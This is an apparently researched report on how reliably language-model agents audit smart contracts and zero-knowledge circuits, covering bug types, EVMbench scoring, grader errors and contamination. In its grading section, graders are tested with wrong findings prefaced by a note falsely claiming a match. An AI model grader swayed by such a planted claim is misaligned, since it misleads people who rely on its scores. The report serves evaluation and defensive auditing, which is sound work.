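# How reliably language models find soundness bugs in smart contracts and proof circuits

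## What an audit of a contract or a proof circuit has to rule out

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves assets according to its own rules. A zero-knowledge proof is a short proof that shows a statement is true without revealing the private data that makes it true. A proof circuit is the set of equations this private data must satisfy for the proof to be accepted. The two are often used together, with a contract holding the money and a circuit defining who can withdraw it. One missing line in either can lead to the loss of everything the code protects, so before launch, teams pay outsiders to search for such omissions in an audit.

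Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 48 people who build or audit zero-knowledge systems and found that 85% of the developers and 83% of the auditors used interactive language models, though only 12 of the 48 were auditors. How much assurance an audit that uses a language model gives depends first on what it has to rule out, and contracts and circuits fail in rather different ways.

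### How contracts fail

A bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, but Ethereum's security report *Trillion dollar security* explains that nobody can intervene or undo a transaction once a blockchain has recorded it. The code is also usually public and fixed, and the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance's *Introduction to Smart Contract Security* (2025) points out that this gives attackers plenty of time to study it. Bugs can also cause losses without any theft. Ethereum's guide *Smart contract security* lists both the theft of 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called the DAO and a fault in the Parity wallet that permanently locked up more than $300 million.

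A team can partly work around this by having one contract keep the balances and forward every call to a second contract, which the team can replace. It can also build in an emergency stop. But *Testing smart contracts*, another Ethereum guide, notes that an upgrade only helps if the team finds the flaw before an attacker does. With either measure, users must also trust whoever controls it.

Most contract bugs fall into a few categories. The figures in the table come from *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026), which classifies 23,818 public findings from 22 audit firms, along with 218 real exploits with total losses of about $7.76 billion, between January 2022 and March 2026.

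| Kind of bug | What goes wrong | Share of audit findings | Losses from exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Strangers can call a function meant for the owner or another approved account | 9.8% | $994 million |
| Reentrancy | The contract pays out before it updates its books, and the recipient calls back in the meantime | 2.1% | $256 million |
| Arithmetic | A number runs past the range its variable can hold, or a calculation comes out wrong | 5.4% | $288 million |
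| Price manipulation | The contract trusts a market price that an attacker can distort for a moment | 4.3% | $666 million |
| Protocol-specific logic | The code runs as written but breaks a rule that this particular product depends on | 14.6% | $298 million |

Bug categories overlap. *CyberChainBench* (2026), a benchmark of real attacks on contracts, groups overflows and broken business rules under "accounting error" and adds a separate category for inputs that the contract fails to check. If a missing access check lets someone manipulate a price, the benchmark classifies the incident by the smallest code change that would fix it. Any claim that an auditor is good at one category and bad at another therefore depends somewhat on who classified the bugs.

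Protocol-specific logic bugs are the largest row by number of findings and the hardest to describe in advance. A reviewer who has learned what reentrancy looks like can recognise it in any contract, but has to know what a lending contract is for to see that it credits interest to the wrong party. This report says a contract has a "soundness bug" only when it accepts a state its own rules should forbid, and many of the logic bugs are of this kind.

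The largest losses in Beyer's data are missing from the table because they have little to do with contract code. Stolen private keys account for 24.4% of the dollars lost and phishing for 19.5%. An audit covers one fixed version of the source code within an agreed scope. It does not cover how the team stores its keys or who can edit its website, so no human or machine auditor can rule out those losses by reading the contract.

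### What a zero-knowledge proof promises

A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover, who makes the proof, and a verifier, who checks it. In a private payment system, the prover might claim to own an unspent coin in a common pool without saying which coin. To make such a claim provable, a developer writes it as constraints, which are polynomial equations in a finite field. Here, that means addition and multiplication work as usual, except that numbers wrap around at a large prime, like hours on a clock. A witness is a list of values, including private inputs and intermediate results, that satisfies all the constraints. The prover uses the witness to produce the proof, and the verifier checks the proof against the public values without seeing the private ones.

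Such a system should have three properties:

- Completeness: an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement.
- Soundness: a dishonest prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

If the constraints are too strict, the verifier rejects honest provers' proofs, and completeness fails. This can freeze a system, but people notice it. If the constraints are too loose, the circuit is under-constrained, meaning it lacks an equation it needs, and a dishonest prover can choose a value that the circuit should have forced. Soundness then fails, and the failure may go unnoticed. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) remark in *SoK* that when a system hides its users' data, it can be hard to tell whether an attack has happened.

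Such bugs occur in production. A flaw in Orchard, the largest private pool of the cryptocurrency Zcash, went unnoticed for years and could have allowed counterfeiting. In *ZKFUZZ*, Takahashi, Kim and colleagues (2025) cite an under-constrained circuit in zkSync, a system that processes Ethereum transactions in bulk. When the flaw came to light, it put $1.9 billion at risk from a malicious prover. In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on this kind of system, but Kolozyan and colleagues have since cited an exploit that drained roughly $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, a privacy service.

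Loose constraints arise from a mismatch between two parts of a circuit program. In a language such as Circom, the developer writes both instructions for computing the witness and equations for checking it. The two differ because the equations can only add and multiply, so the program has to do a comparison or a division outside them, with constraints added to check the result. The verifier enforces only the equations. Stephens, Pailoor and Dillig stress in *Automated Verification of Consistency in Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits* that any values that satisfy the constraints will yield a valid proof, however the prover obtained them. A dishonest prover can therefore ignore the developer's instructions.

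Some developers use a zkVM instead of writing constraints by hand. A zkVM is a virtual machine that produces a zero-knowledge proof that a program ran correctly. Its circuit describes the steps of a processor, and the developer writes an ordinary program to run on it. This removes one source of error from each application but concentrates the risk in the zkVM, where a single missing constraint can undermine every program that relies on it.

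### One missing equation

The standard Circom library contains a small circuit that tests whether a number is zero. It should output 1 if its input is 0, and 0 otherwise. RareSkills' *Compute then constrain*, a tutorial for circuit developers, derives it as a pair of equations, which come to this:

out = 1 − in·inv

in·out = 0

Here inv is a helper value that the prover supplies. An honest prover sets it to the inverse of the input, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by the input. Zero has no inverse, so for an input of 0 the honest prover sets inv to 0.

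Suppose in = 5 and, to keep the numbers small, the arithmetic wraps around at 11. The inverse of 5 is 9, since 5·9 = 45 is one more than a multiple of 11. The first equation gives out = 1 − 1 = 0, the right answer, and the second holds because 5·0 = 0. For in = 0, the first equation gives out = 1, and the second holds because 0·1 = 0.

Without the second equation, a dishonest prover with in = 5 can ignore the instructions and set inv = 0. The remaining equation then holds with out = 1 − 5·0 = 1, so the verifier accepts a proof that 5 is zero. The prover could obtain any other output by solving the first equation for inv. With the second equation restored, the claim fails because 5·1 is 5, not 0. Two nonzero numbers never multiply to zero when the arithmetic wraps around at a prime, so this equation forces out to be 0 for every nonzero input.

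The developer's tests would not have revealed that the second equation was missing, because an honest prover's values satisfy it anyway. For an input of 5, the honest instructions compute 9 and return 0 with or without that equation. The developer could test all eleven possible inputs in this toy field and get the right answer every time.

Tests that use only valid runs can miss soundness failures. In *Lie to Me*, Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026) tested the compilers and libraries of four circuit languages by splicing pairs of valid runs into false witnesses and checking whether the software accepted any. A comparison tester that used only valid runs, with the same budget, exposed none of the soundness failures they found this way. Contracts have a milder version of the problem, because their tests also tend to confirm that the code works in normal use. *A guide to smart contract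 security tools* reports that, across dozens of reviews its writers conducted, the amount of code covered by a client's unit tests had no effect on the number or severity of the flaws.

The obvious remedy is a negative test, which gives the circuit a wrong value and checks that the circuit rejects it. *Lessons from the auditing trenches*, by the circuit auditing firm Veridise, recommends such tests. They work for the mistakes a tester thinks of. Corrupting values at random is much less useful because, as Watzinger and colleagues explain, a random change usually breaks some unrelated equation. The circuit then rejects the witness because of that equation, and the bug stays hidden.

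An auditor can also report a bug in the same circuit where there is none. When the input is 0, the equations allow inv to take any value, so an auditor who treats every free value as a bug will report this one. RareSkills notes that it has no consequence, since the output is still 1 whatever inv is.

Nor does a circuit have to leave the prover a choice in order to be unsound. Stephens and colleagues give the example of a reward circuit that should divide an amount by a million and round down. Its only constraint says that the output times a million equals the input. For an input of 1 the right answer is 0, but the one value that satisfies the constraint is the inverse of a million in the field, which is larger than the input itself. A tool that checks only whether each input has a single possible output would pass this circuit. (An honest test with an input of 1 would fail and give the game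 away. A developer who tried only exact multiples of a million would see nothing wrong.)

Small errors like these also spread, because developers build large circuits out of small ones. *Common Circom Pitfalls and How to Dodge Them* (Besier, 2025) uses the library's equality check as an example. The check subtracts one number from the other and passes the difference to the is-zero circuit. If that circuit lacked its second equation, a prover could pass off any two numbers as equal.

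### How circuit bugs divide by type

Chaliasos and colleagues made the first large count of vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, a common family of short proofs. They collected 141 from audit reports, public disclosures and bug trackers between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 99 were in circuits, 23 in the software that makes and checks the proofs, 13 in the code that connects the proof system to an application, and 6 in compilers. Of the circuit bugs, 95 left the circuit under-constrained, one left it over-constrained, and three were errors in computing the witness.

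Some of that imbalance probably comes from how people look for bugs. The survey drew on high-impact findings from audits, and ordinary tests have a fair chance of catching an over-constrained circuit before an audit because it rejects honest users. Takahashi and colleagues used a broader definition of a bug when they searched 452 real circuits. Nearly half of the bugs in their evaluation were either over-constrained circuits or cases where an input crashes the witness computation but still satisfies the constraints.

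The root causes are more informative than the types. Kolozyan and colleagues sorted 70 Circom bugs in a similar way. The two columns below are not independent, because 29 of those bugs came from the earlier dataset.

| Root cause | Chaliasos and colleagues | Kolozyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wrongly translated into constraints | 34 (34%) | 18 (26%) |
| Missing constraints on inputs | 25 (25%) | 22 (31%) |
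| Value assigned but never constrained | 14 (14%) | 6 (9%) |
| Unsafe reuse of another circuit | 9 (9%) | 10 (14%) |
| Errors in finite-field arithmetic | 8 (8%) | 4 (6%) |
| Bad circuit or protocol design | 4 (4%) | 6 (9%) |
| Specification wrongly implemented | no such category | 3 (4%) |
| Other | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 99 | 70 |

Bugs in the third row are easy for a machine to find, because a simple search can detect when a program computes a value that no equation mentions. The first two rows make up just under 60% of each dataset, and whether something is a bug there mostly depends on what the developer intended. A circuit that doesn't check the range of its input can be safe if every caller has already checked it, and developers often leave the check out on purpose to save computation. The is-zero circuit without its second equation would belong in the first row, and recognizing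 the fault requires knowing that the output was supposed to mean "this is zero".

These counts cover only bugs that somebody found and published, so a class of bug that auditors reliably overlook would hardly appear in them. A benchmark that draws its test cases from the same reports would have the same gap. Veridise rated 90% of the missing-constraint bugs in its last 100 audits as critical or high severity. The firm has a commercial interest in that figure because it sells such audits, but the figure is plausible, since an under-constrained circuit can let a prover convince a verifier of a false statement.

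The 13 bugs in connecting code are few, but they deserve attention because an audit that covers only the contract or only the circuit can miss them. Veridise describes a platform where users proved statements about their encrypted balances. On some code paths, the contract failed to check that the proof used the user's current balance, so users could in effect choose their own. A reviewer who read only the circuit would have missed this bug because the check belonged in the contract.

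### Who looks for these bugs, and with what

Three groups do most of the searching for bugs. Audit firms review a fixed version of the code for a fee and write a report. In audit contests, many reviewers examine the code for a set period, and those who report valid bugs share a prize. Bounty hunters search code that is often already live, under a standing offer of a reward. Chaliasos and colleagues mention bounties of up to $500,000 for a single vulnerability in a proof system. People still lead the work. In the survey by Kolozyan and colleagues, 79% of developers and 83% of auditors reported reviewing code manually.

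Audit tools differ mainly in what a clean result means. A static analyser looks for bug patterns in code without running it. It finishes in seconds, but it raises some false alarms and is little help with bugs that no pattern describes. A fuzzer runs the code on many generated inputs and checks whether any of them breaks a rule. When one does, the fuzzer can report the inputs that caused the failure, which are strong evidence of a bug. When it reports nothing, it may not have tried the right input.

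Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns, turns each path through the program into a formula, and uses a solver to check whether any input could break a stated rule. If it finishes, the result covers every input on the paths it explored, but it may run out of time on complex code. Formal verification goes further and produces a machine-checked proof that code, or a model of it, meets a written specification. The value of that proof depends on whether the specification and the model are right. Kolozyan and colleagues warn that a proof checker will accept a proof of a misstated theorem even though it establishes nothing.

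A language-model agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, files and memory and runs it in a loop. The model reads comments and documentation along with the code, so it may find bugs that depend on what the developer intended. It can also run any of the other tools through the scaffold. The agent produces a list of suspected bugs, some of which may be false, and an empty list does not guarantee that the code is free of bugs.

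## Scoring an auditor: recall, precision and the answer key

An agent's list of suspected bugs can miss real bugs and include false ones, and published scores often measure only one of these errors. Suppose a codebase has 500 functions, 10 of which contain a bug. An agent flags 25 functions, and 5 of those are buggy.

| | Buggy | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false positives, FP) | 25 |
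| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives, FN) | 470 (true negatives, TN) | 475 |
| Total | 10 | 490 | 500 |

Four measures come from this table:

- Recall, the share of the real bugs that the tool reports, is TP/(TP + FN) = 5/10 = 50%.
- Precision, the share of reports that are real bugs, is TP/(TP + FP) = 5/25 = 20%.
- The false-discovery share, which is the share of reports that are wrong, is FP/(TP + FP) = 20/25 = 80%.
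- The false-positive rate, which is the share of sound functions that the tool wrongly flags, is FP/(FP + TN) = 20/490, or about 4%.

The last two are easy to confuse because both count the same 20 false alarms. One is the share of the tool's reports that are false alarms, and the other is the share of all the sound code that the tool wrongly flagged. A buyer who reads "4% false positives" will probably expect one report in 25 to be wrong, but here 20 of the 25 reports are wrong.

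Precision also depends on how common bugs are. If 250 of the 500 functions were buggy and the tool kept the same recall and false-positive rate, it would flag 125 buggy functions and about 10 sound ones. Its precision would jump from 20% to about 92% without the tool getting any better. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (2026) tested 15 models on a buggy and a sound version of each contract. That design gives a true false-positive rate, because the researchers know which versions are sound, but a precision figure from such a test would not carry over to ordinary code. (The program that sorted the models' free-text answers was 92% accurate, which adds some error of its own.)

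In an ordinary audit, nobody has counted the sound items or agreed on what counts as an item, which could be a function, a line or a path through the code. A "false positive rate" for an audit may therefore be the share of reports that are wrong. Nethermind's *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026), a post by a firm that sells the audit tool AuditAgent, argues that calculating a false-positive rate requires knowing everything a tool flags. That would be enough for precision if someone also checked each report, but a false-positive rate also requires the amount of sound code. The post describes a filter that cut the tool's output from 3,230 items to 798. These items are labeled "flagged findings" in the text and "false positives" in a caption. If 798 is the whole output, they can't all be false, because the tool found about 80 of the 120 known bugs in the test.

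Some reports combine precision and recall into a single number, F1, equal to 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). In the example it comes to 0.29. F1 weights the two equally, although a missed bug may cost a project all its money and a false alarm may take only an afternoon to check. Engineers at the payments company Block warn that an auditor can get a respectable F1 despite raising a painful number of false alarms or missing the one bug that mattered.

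### How a second model grades the report

Much of the argument about scoring concerns EVMbench, a benchmark that OpenAI released with the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) explains that the benchmark's bugs come from 40 audits, most of them public contests. In the detection test, an agent examines a codebase in a container without internet access and writes a report in a single run. A second model grades the report against an answer key, the list of accepted bugs.

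Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) describes a grader that reads the whole report alongside one entry from the answer key and decides whether the report found that bug. The entry counts as found only if the report identifies the same underlying flaw, in the same code path and repairable by the same fix. The grader repeats this for every entry, and the score is recall against the key, meaning the share of entries found.

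The grader can make mistakes too. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026), a study on behalf of Zhejiang University and the security firm BlockSec, tested three OpenAI models as graders. GPT-5 rewrote the answer key's findings in three ways. The first set of rewrites changed small details but still identified the right bug. The second changed the findings enough to make them wrong. The third was also wrong but began with a note claiming that the findings matched the key.

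| Grader | Valid findings accepted | Wrong findings accepted | Wrong findings with the note accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 120 of 120 | 3 of 120 (2.5%) | 4 of 120 (3.3%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 120 of 120 | 1 of 120 (0.8%) | 1 of 120 (0.8%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 120 of 120 | 1 of 120 (0.8%) | 1 of 120 (0.8%) |

All three graders accepted the same wrong finding, apparently because the rewrite stayed too close to the real bug. Even at GPT-5's rate of accepting wrong findings, an agent that described 60 bugs wrongly would get credit for only one or two.

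This was a fairly easy test, though, because every finding started out as text from the key. Real agents use their own words, describe half of a bug or merge two into one. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) tested a grader on 50 real findings in ordinary software. Two doctoral students in security labelled the findings without seeing the grader's decisions, and the grader agreed with them on 48. It rejected the other two, which the students had accepted. Graders may therefore give real reports a little too little credit, which BlockSec's test would not detect, but 50 findings are too few to say how much. People don't match findings perfectly either. In *Beyond Code Reasoning* (2026), a study of an audit tool called SPECA, initial agreement in the manual check was 93%.

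The matching rule probably matters more than these errors. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) gave a model credit for naming the right type of bug, even if it pointed to the wrong file. Nethermind's in-house scorer requires the right contract, function, issue and consequences for a full match, and records a partial match if only the consequences are wrong. The same report could score quite differently under these two rules and EVMbench's.

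### Findings outside the answer key

A grader can only look for bugs listed in the answer key. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't reliably tell whether a finding outside the key is a real bug that people missed or a false alarm. EVMbench ignores such findings, so an agent can report hundreds of suspicions without lowering its score. Nethermind's scorer instead counts every unmatched finding as false.

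Neither approach is right, as Tal and colleagues found when they ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on small web applications. They work for Snyk, a security vendor, and took their reference list from its static analyser. In one application, all 25 runs reported a database injection that was not on the list, in a helper function that only logs text and never reaches a database. In another, all 25 runs reported the same type of bug, also missing from the list, but Snyk concluded that this one was probably real. Agreement across runs therefore did not distinguish the probable bug from the false alarm.

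SPECA's results show how much the choice can change a score. The tool checks code against rules taken from the code's specification. The researchers ran it on ten Ethereum clients and libraries from an audit contest. These programs run the network and are not smart contracts. The contest had received 366 submissions and accepted 15 bugs. SPECA's final list had 72 findings, and its *Reproducing RQ1* defines three ways to count the correct ones.

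| What counts as correct | Findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Only matches to the contest's 15 bugs | 19 | 26.4% |
| Also true minor issues and bugs that developers fixed | 43 | 59.7% |
| Also possible but unconfirmed issues | 48 | 66.7% |

The strictest count is clearly too harsh, because it treats four findings as errors even though developers fixed the bugs. None of these bugs had appeared in the 366 submissions. The tool's headline F1 of 0.80 comes from the loosest count, which gives credit for issues that nobody has confirmed. The strictest count would give an F1 of about 0.42.

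### Entries that are wrong

OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits contracts and maintains a widely used library of contract code, reviewed part of EVMbench's answer key two weeks after the launch. It looked at audits dated after August 2025 and concluded that four bugs rated "high" were invalid. All four came from code for Tempo, a payments blockchain, and OpenZeppelin argues that none of the described attacks work.

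| Part of Tempo | Claimed flaw | OpenZeppelin's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Fee exchange | Reentrancy lets a user drain the pool | Every nested call still reduces the user's balance, so taking out more than they own cancels the whole transaction |
| Payment vouchers | A signed voucher works again on another network | The signature covers the network's identity |
| Payment channel closing | A subtraction that goes below zero releases the deposit | The language cancels the transaction when that happens |
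| Stablecoin exchange | A user can cancel an order twice and get two refunds | The first cancellation clears the order's owner, so the second fails a check |

The first and third objections rely on the same fact. Since version 0.8, Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, has by default cancelled any transaction in which a subtraction goes below zero. OpenZeppelin sells audits and was preparing its own AI tools, so it had an interest in finding fault. But its objections are specific enough for anyone with the code to check, and they don't involve disputes about severity.

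Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm seems to have replied publicly. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026), a news report later that month on BlockSec's criticisms, included no response from them. OpenAI's announcement now lists 117 bugs, down from 120 at launch, without explaining the change. It may be a partial correction, though four entries were disputed and the count fell by only three.

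Four wrong entries in an answer key of 120 are worth 3.3 percentage points. An agent loses those points if it correctly reports no bug and gains them if it repeats the key's mistakes. In BlockSec's rerun of the benchmark, four bugs separated the agents in ninth and sixteenth place. The error rate in the rest of the key is unknown, and the Tempo entries may not be typical because they didn't come from public contests.

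Other datasets have similar problems. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (2026) criticises public datasets of vulnerable contracts for duplicates, inconsistent labels and overly synthetic samples. *TxBench* (2026) cites earlier research showing that labels mined from existing records of software defects are often wrong.

### Answers a model may have seen

If a benchmark's answers were in a model's training data, the model may recall a bug instead of finding it. This is likely for EVMbench because many of the public contest reports predate the models' training cutoffs, the dates after which a model has seen little or no text. According to Peng and colleagues, about 36 of the 40 codebases come from contests that ended before August 2025. OpenZeppelin gives the cutoff as May 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2.

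Cutting off internet access during the test only stops an agent from looking up the answers. EVMbench also includes a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter its files out of future training data, but this doesn't help with contest reports a model has already seen. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* mentions some tasks from unreleased contracts, which should have been less likely to be in models' training data at launch. If these are the Tempo tasks, as seems likely, they include the four entries that OpenZeppelin disputes.

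None of this proves that models memorised the answers, and Peng and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of it. To avoid the problem, they collected 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026 and tested models that had all been released by 19 February. The best agent found 65% of the new bugs it was graded on, compared with 47.5% of the benchmark's. Contamination alone would produce the opposite result. But each new task had only one bug, which attackers had already exploited, so the new bugs may have been easier to find. The comparison therefore can't show how much contamination inflated the older scores.

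OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends a more direct check, which is to test whether a model can reproduce details of a task before working on it. New test cases only help for a while, because a model trained later in 2026 could have read about BlockSec's 22 attacks too.

### Why rankings move around

That 65% was 13 out of 20, because two of the 22 attacks produced no usable grade for this agent. With so few cases, which bugs happen to be in the test can change the result a lot. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the agent's underlying success rate, using a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

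Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed in simulations that the usual formula gives intervals that are too narrow on small benchmarks. If an agent got 20 out of 20, that formula would report no uncertainty at all. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for a success rate p on n cases is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

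For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.65 and n = 20, the interval is (0.746 ± 0.230)/1.192, so the agent might find anywhere from about 43% to 82% of such bugs.

The ranking is therefore fragile. The top two agents both found 13 bugs, and the second ranked lower only because it was graded on all 22 attacks, while the first was graded on 20. Even the gap between first and last place, 13 out of 20 against 6 out of 20, is of borderline statistical significance. If the two samples were independent, equally good agents would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time.

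Even with all 120 bugs in EVMbench, the interval around the top score in BlockSec's rerun runs from about 39% to 56%. This interval treats the bugs as independent, but they come from only 40 codebases. An agent that misunderstands one codebase may miss every bug in it, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The model's own randomness adds to this. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) scanned the same software ten times with identical settings. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but the findings varied. Of 243 distinct findings, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. Tal and colleagues found that models reported known bugs much more consistently. In 134 of the 158 cases where a model found a known bug, it did so in all five runs, whereas 80 of the 161 findings outside the reference list appeared only once. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*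 (2026), no model gave consistent results across three identical runs. These tests used ordinary software, so the figures may not hold for contracts.

Peng and colleagues ran most of their agents once and gave no confidence intervals. They found that changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 5 points, and that one Gemini agent ranked second on EVMbench but last on the new attacks. They conclude that rankings depend on the setup and the dataset. That may well be true, but some of these differences could be due to chance, and single runs can't show how much.

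### What a usable score must state

OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to describe the claim they are testing, the system, its budget and the checks they made for misleading results. OpenZeppelin adds that benchmark entries should have working demonstrations and a process for disputes. For an audit tool, a score is usable if it comes with:

- **Counts for both measures.** "13 of 20 known bugs, from 90 reports" tells a buyer more than "65% detection". It should also say how many of the other reports someone confirmed, rejected or left unchecked.
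- **The answer key and matching rule.** This includes who checked the entries, what counts as a match and how often the grader agrees with people on real reports.
- **Dates.** The model's training cutoff matters only next to the date on which each answer became public.
- **Runs and a confidence interval.** A score from one run differs from an average or from the combined findings of ten runs. Combining runs can raise recall, but it also adds false alarms.
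- **The whole system.** The model, scaffold, budget and human help all affect the result. SPECA found all 15 contest bugs only after experts wrote seven of the rules it used. With automatically generated rules alone, it found eight.

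## Estimating how many contract bugs a model will miss

Nobody can directly count the bugs left in a contract after an agent audits it, so the usual substitute is the agent's recall on code whose bugs are already known. Many of the published recall figures for contracts come from EVMbench.

Besides detection, the benchmark tests patching, where the agent has to repair a bug while keeping the contract working, and exploitation, where it has to drain a contract's funds on a private test blockchain. The answer key for detection contains only high-severity bugs that could cost users money, so it covers less than an ordinary audit.

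Two sets of results have been published. GPT-5.3-Codex scores 71.0% on exploitation in OpenAI's announcement, which now covers 117 bugs, and 72.2% in the 120-bug version, which later studies use. For the 120-bug version, The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives a patching score of 41.5% for GPT-5.3-Codex and a best detection score of 45.6%, by Claude Opus 4.6, so the best model for detection at launch missed more than half of the bugs.

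OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stopped after finding one bug instead of checking the rest of the code. This may be partly because an auditor gets no signal when it has found the last bug, whereas an agent trying to drain a contract can see when it has succeeded. Finding bugs also seems harder than fixing them. Peng and colleagues cite a test from the original EVMbench paper in which GPT-5.2 patched 90.2% of the bugs when given a hint about which mechanism was broken.

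Contest code may also be easier to audit than a large project's code. OpenAI notes that many widely used contracts have had far more scrutiny than those in the benchmark, so their remaining bugs may be harder to find.

### A wider test in March 2026

The original study tested 14 configurations, each a model in a particular scaffold with particular settings. It nearly always ran a model in its own maker's scaffold, so nobody could tell whether the model or the scaffold was responsible for the results. Peng and colleagues ran 26 configurations on the same 120 bugs, using four families of models and three scaffolds (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode).

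| Model | Scaffold | Bugs found, of 120 | Codebases with at least one bug found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 57 (47.5%) | 30 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | OpenCode | 45 (37.5%) | 30 of 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenCode | 43 (35.8%) | 24 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 37 (30.8%) | 24 of 38 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | Codex CLI | 34 (28.3%) | 23 of 40 |
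| GPT-5.3-Codex, low effort | Codex CLI | 33 (27.5%) | 23 of 40 |
| GLM-5 | OpenCode | 25 (20.8%) | 19 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | OpenCode | 20 (16.7%) | 16 of 40 |

A total below 40 in the last column means that some runs timed out before the agent submitted a report. The score's denominator is still 120, so the misses in the table include every bug in a codebase where the run timed out. Claude Opus 4.5 timed out on five codebases in OpenCode and still came third.

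In five of six comparisons, models found more bugs with OpenCode than with their maker's own scaffold, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points, or two to six bugs. That may be chance, since in a later test, described below, a single model found 32, 34 and 34 bugs with the three scaffolds.

Raising a model's reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much it reasons before it answers, did not reliably help either. GPT-5.2 found 29 bugs at the lowest setting and 34 at the second highest, but no more at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI found 33 at the lowest setting, then 26, 27 and 30 as the effort rose. If a vendor says its auditor runs at maximum effort, that is weak evidence that it misses fewer bugs.

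The model's generation mattered much more. Gemini 3 Pro came last with 20 bugs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, found 42 in the same scaffold.

### Which bugs the agents found and missed

Peng and colleagues tested eight configurations on the 22 recent attacks, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 13 out of 20. No agent completed a profitable exploit in 110 attempts on these incidents.

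Of the 22 bugs, six were found by all or nearly all of the eight configurations, five by only one configuration each, and four by none. A team that ran all eight and kept every report would have found 18 bugs, against 13 for the best single agent, but it would also have had to sort through the false alarms from all eight.

Each of the six easy bugs was a clear mistake in the control flow or arithmetic of a single function, such as a multiplication that could overflow. The easiest codebases on EVMbench similarly had missing access checks or simple reentrancy, and all 26 configurations succeeded on one of these codebases.

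The four that nobody found were a race to initialise a replaceable contract, abuse of a spending allowance connected to a treasury, misuse of a function that adds funds to a trading pool, and a token that could issue too many units with the help of a flash loan (a loan taken and repaid in one transaction). According to Peng and colleagues, the hard incidents typically depend on how several contracts interact or on one protocol's assumptions about another.

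An agent that can recognize a bug pattern can still miss an instance of it. The paper concludes that agents reliably catch well-known patterns, but its data include at least one exception. In one incident, a function meant for a trading pool failed to check who was calling it, which is a very ordinary access-control bug. Only one configuration in eight found it. GLM-5's report on the same contract listed unrelated problems but not the missing check.

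Some hard bugs also look trivial once pointed out. The lending project Abracadabra had four high-severity bugs in EVMbench, and only 4 of the 26 configurations found any of them. All 26 missed one of the four, a calculation that rounded in the wrong direction. In Coinbase's Smart Wallet, an instruction to remove one of a wallet's owners by position could be repeated on another blockchain, where a different owner might hold that position. Only Claude Opus 4.6 found this bug, and its suggested fix matched the real one.

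The clearest example is Sequence, a wallet whose contracts check chains of linked signatures before allowing a transaction. Its code had two high-severity bugs. One let a chained signature bypass a component called the checkpointer, and the other let someone reuse part of a signature that covered several calls. None of the 26 configurations found either bug. Claude Opus 4.6, the best auditor in the test, listed "Checkpointer and Chained Signatures" as secure.

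Calling a vulnerable component safe is worse than not mentioning it, because a human reviewer may then decide to check other code instead. EVMbench doesn't score such statements, so their error rate is unknown. Until someone measures it, a reviewer should probably not treat an agent's list of safe components as evidence that they are safe.

The Sequence audit dates from October 2025, after the training cutoffs that OpenZeppelin gives for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Sequence is therefore one of the few codebases in the benchmark that these models are unlikely to have read about, which might partly explain why they missed both bugs. But the difficulty of the code could also explain this, and two bugs are too few to distinguish between the explanations.

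### Scores since May 2026

The models in that test are now several generations old. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) repeated EVMbench with model versions available at the end of May. It tested each agent with and without a library of 83 "skills", which are folders of written instructions that an agent can open when they seem relevant. The skills came from public collections and mostly contain checklists, rules of thumb and report templates.

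| Model | Released | Found without skills, of 120 | Found with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79 (65.8%) | 97 (80.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 62 (51.7%) | 64 (53.3%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 47 (39.2%) | 50 (41.7%) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 36 (30.0%) | 41 (34.2%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three scaffolds | April 2026 | 32 to 34 | 29 to 32 |

OpenAI's models improved most. The best GPT configuration in March found 35 bugs, and GPT-5.5 found 79 without extra help. Anthropic's models went from 57 to 62, a difference that could be due to chance.

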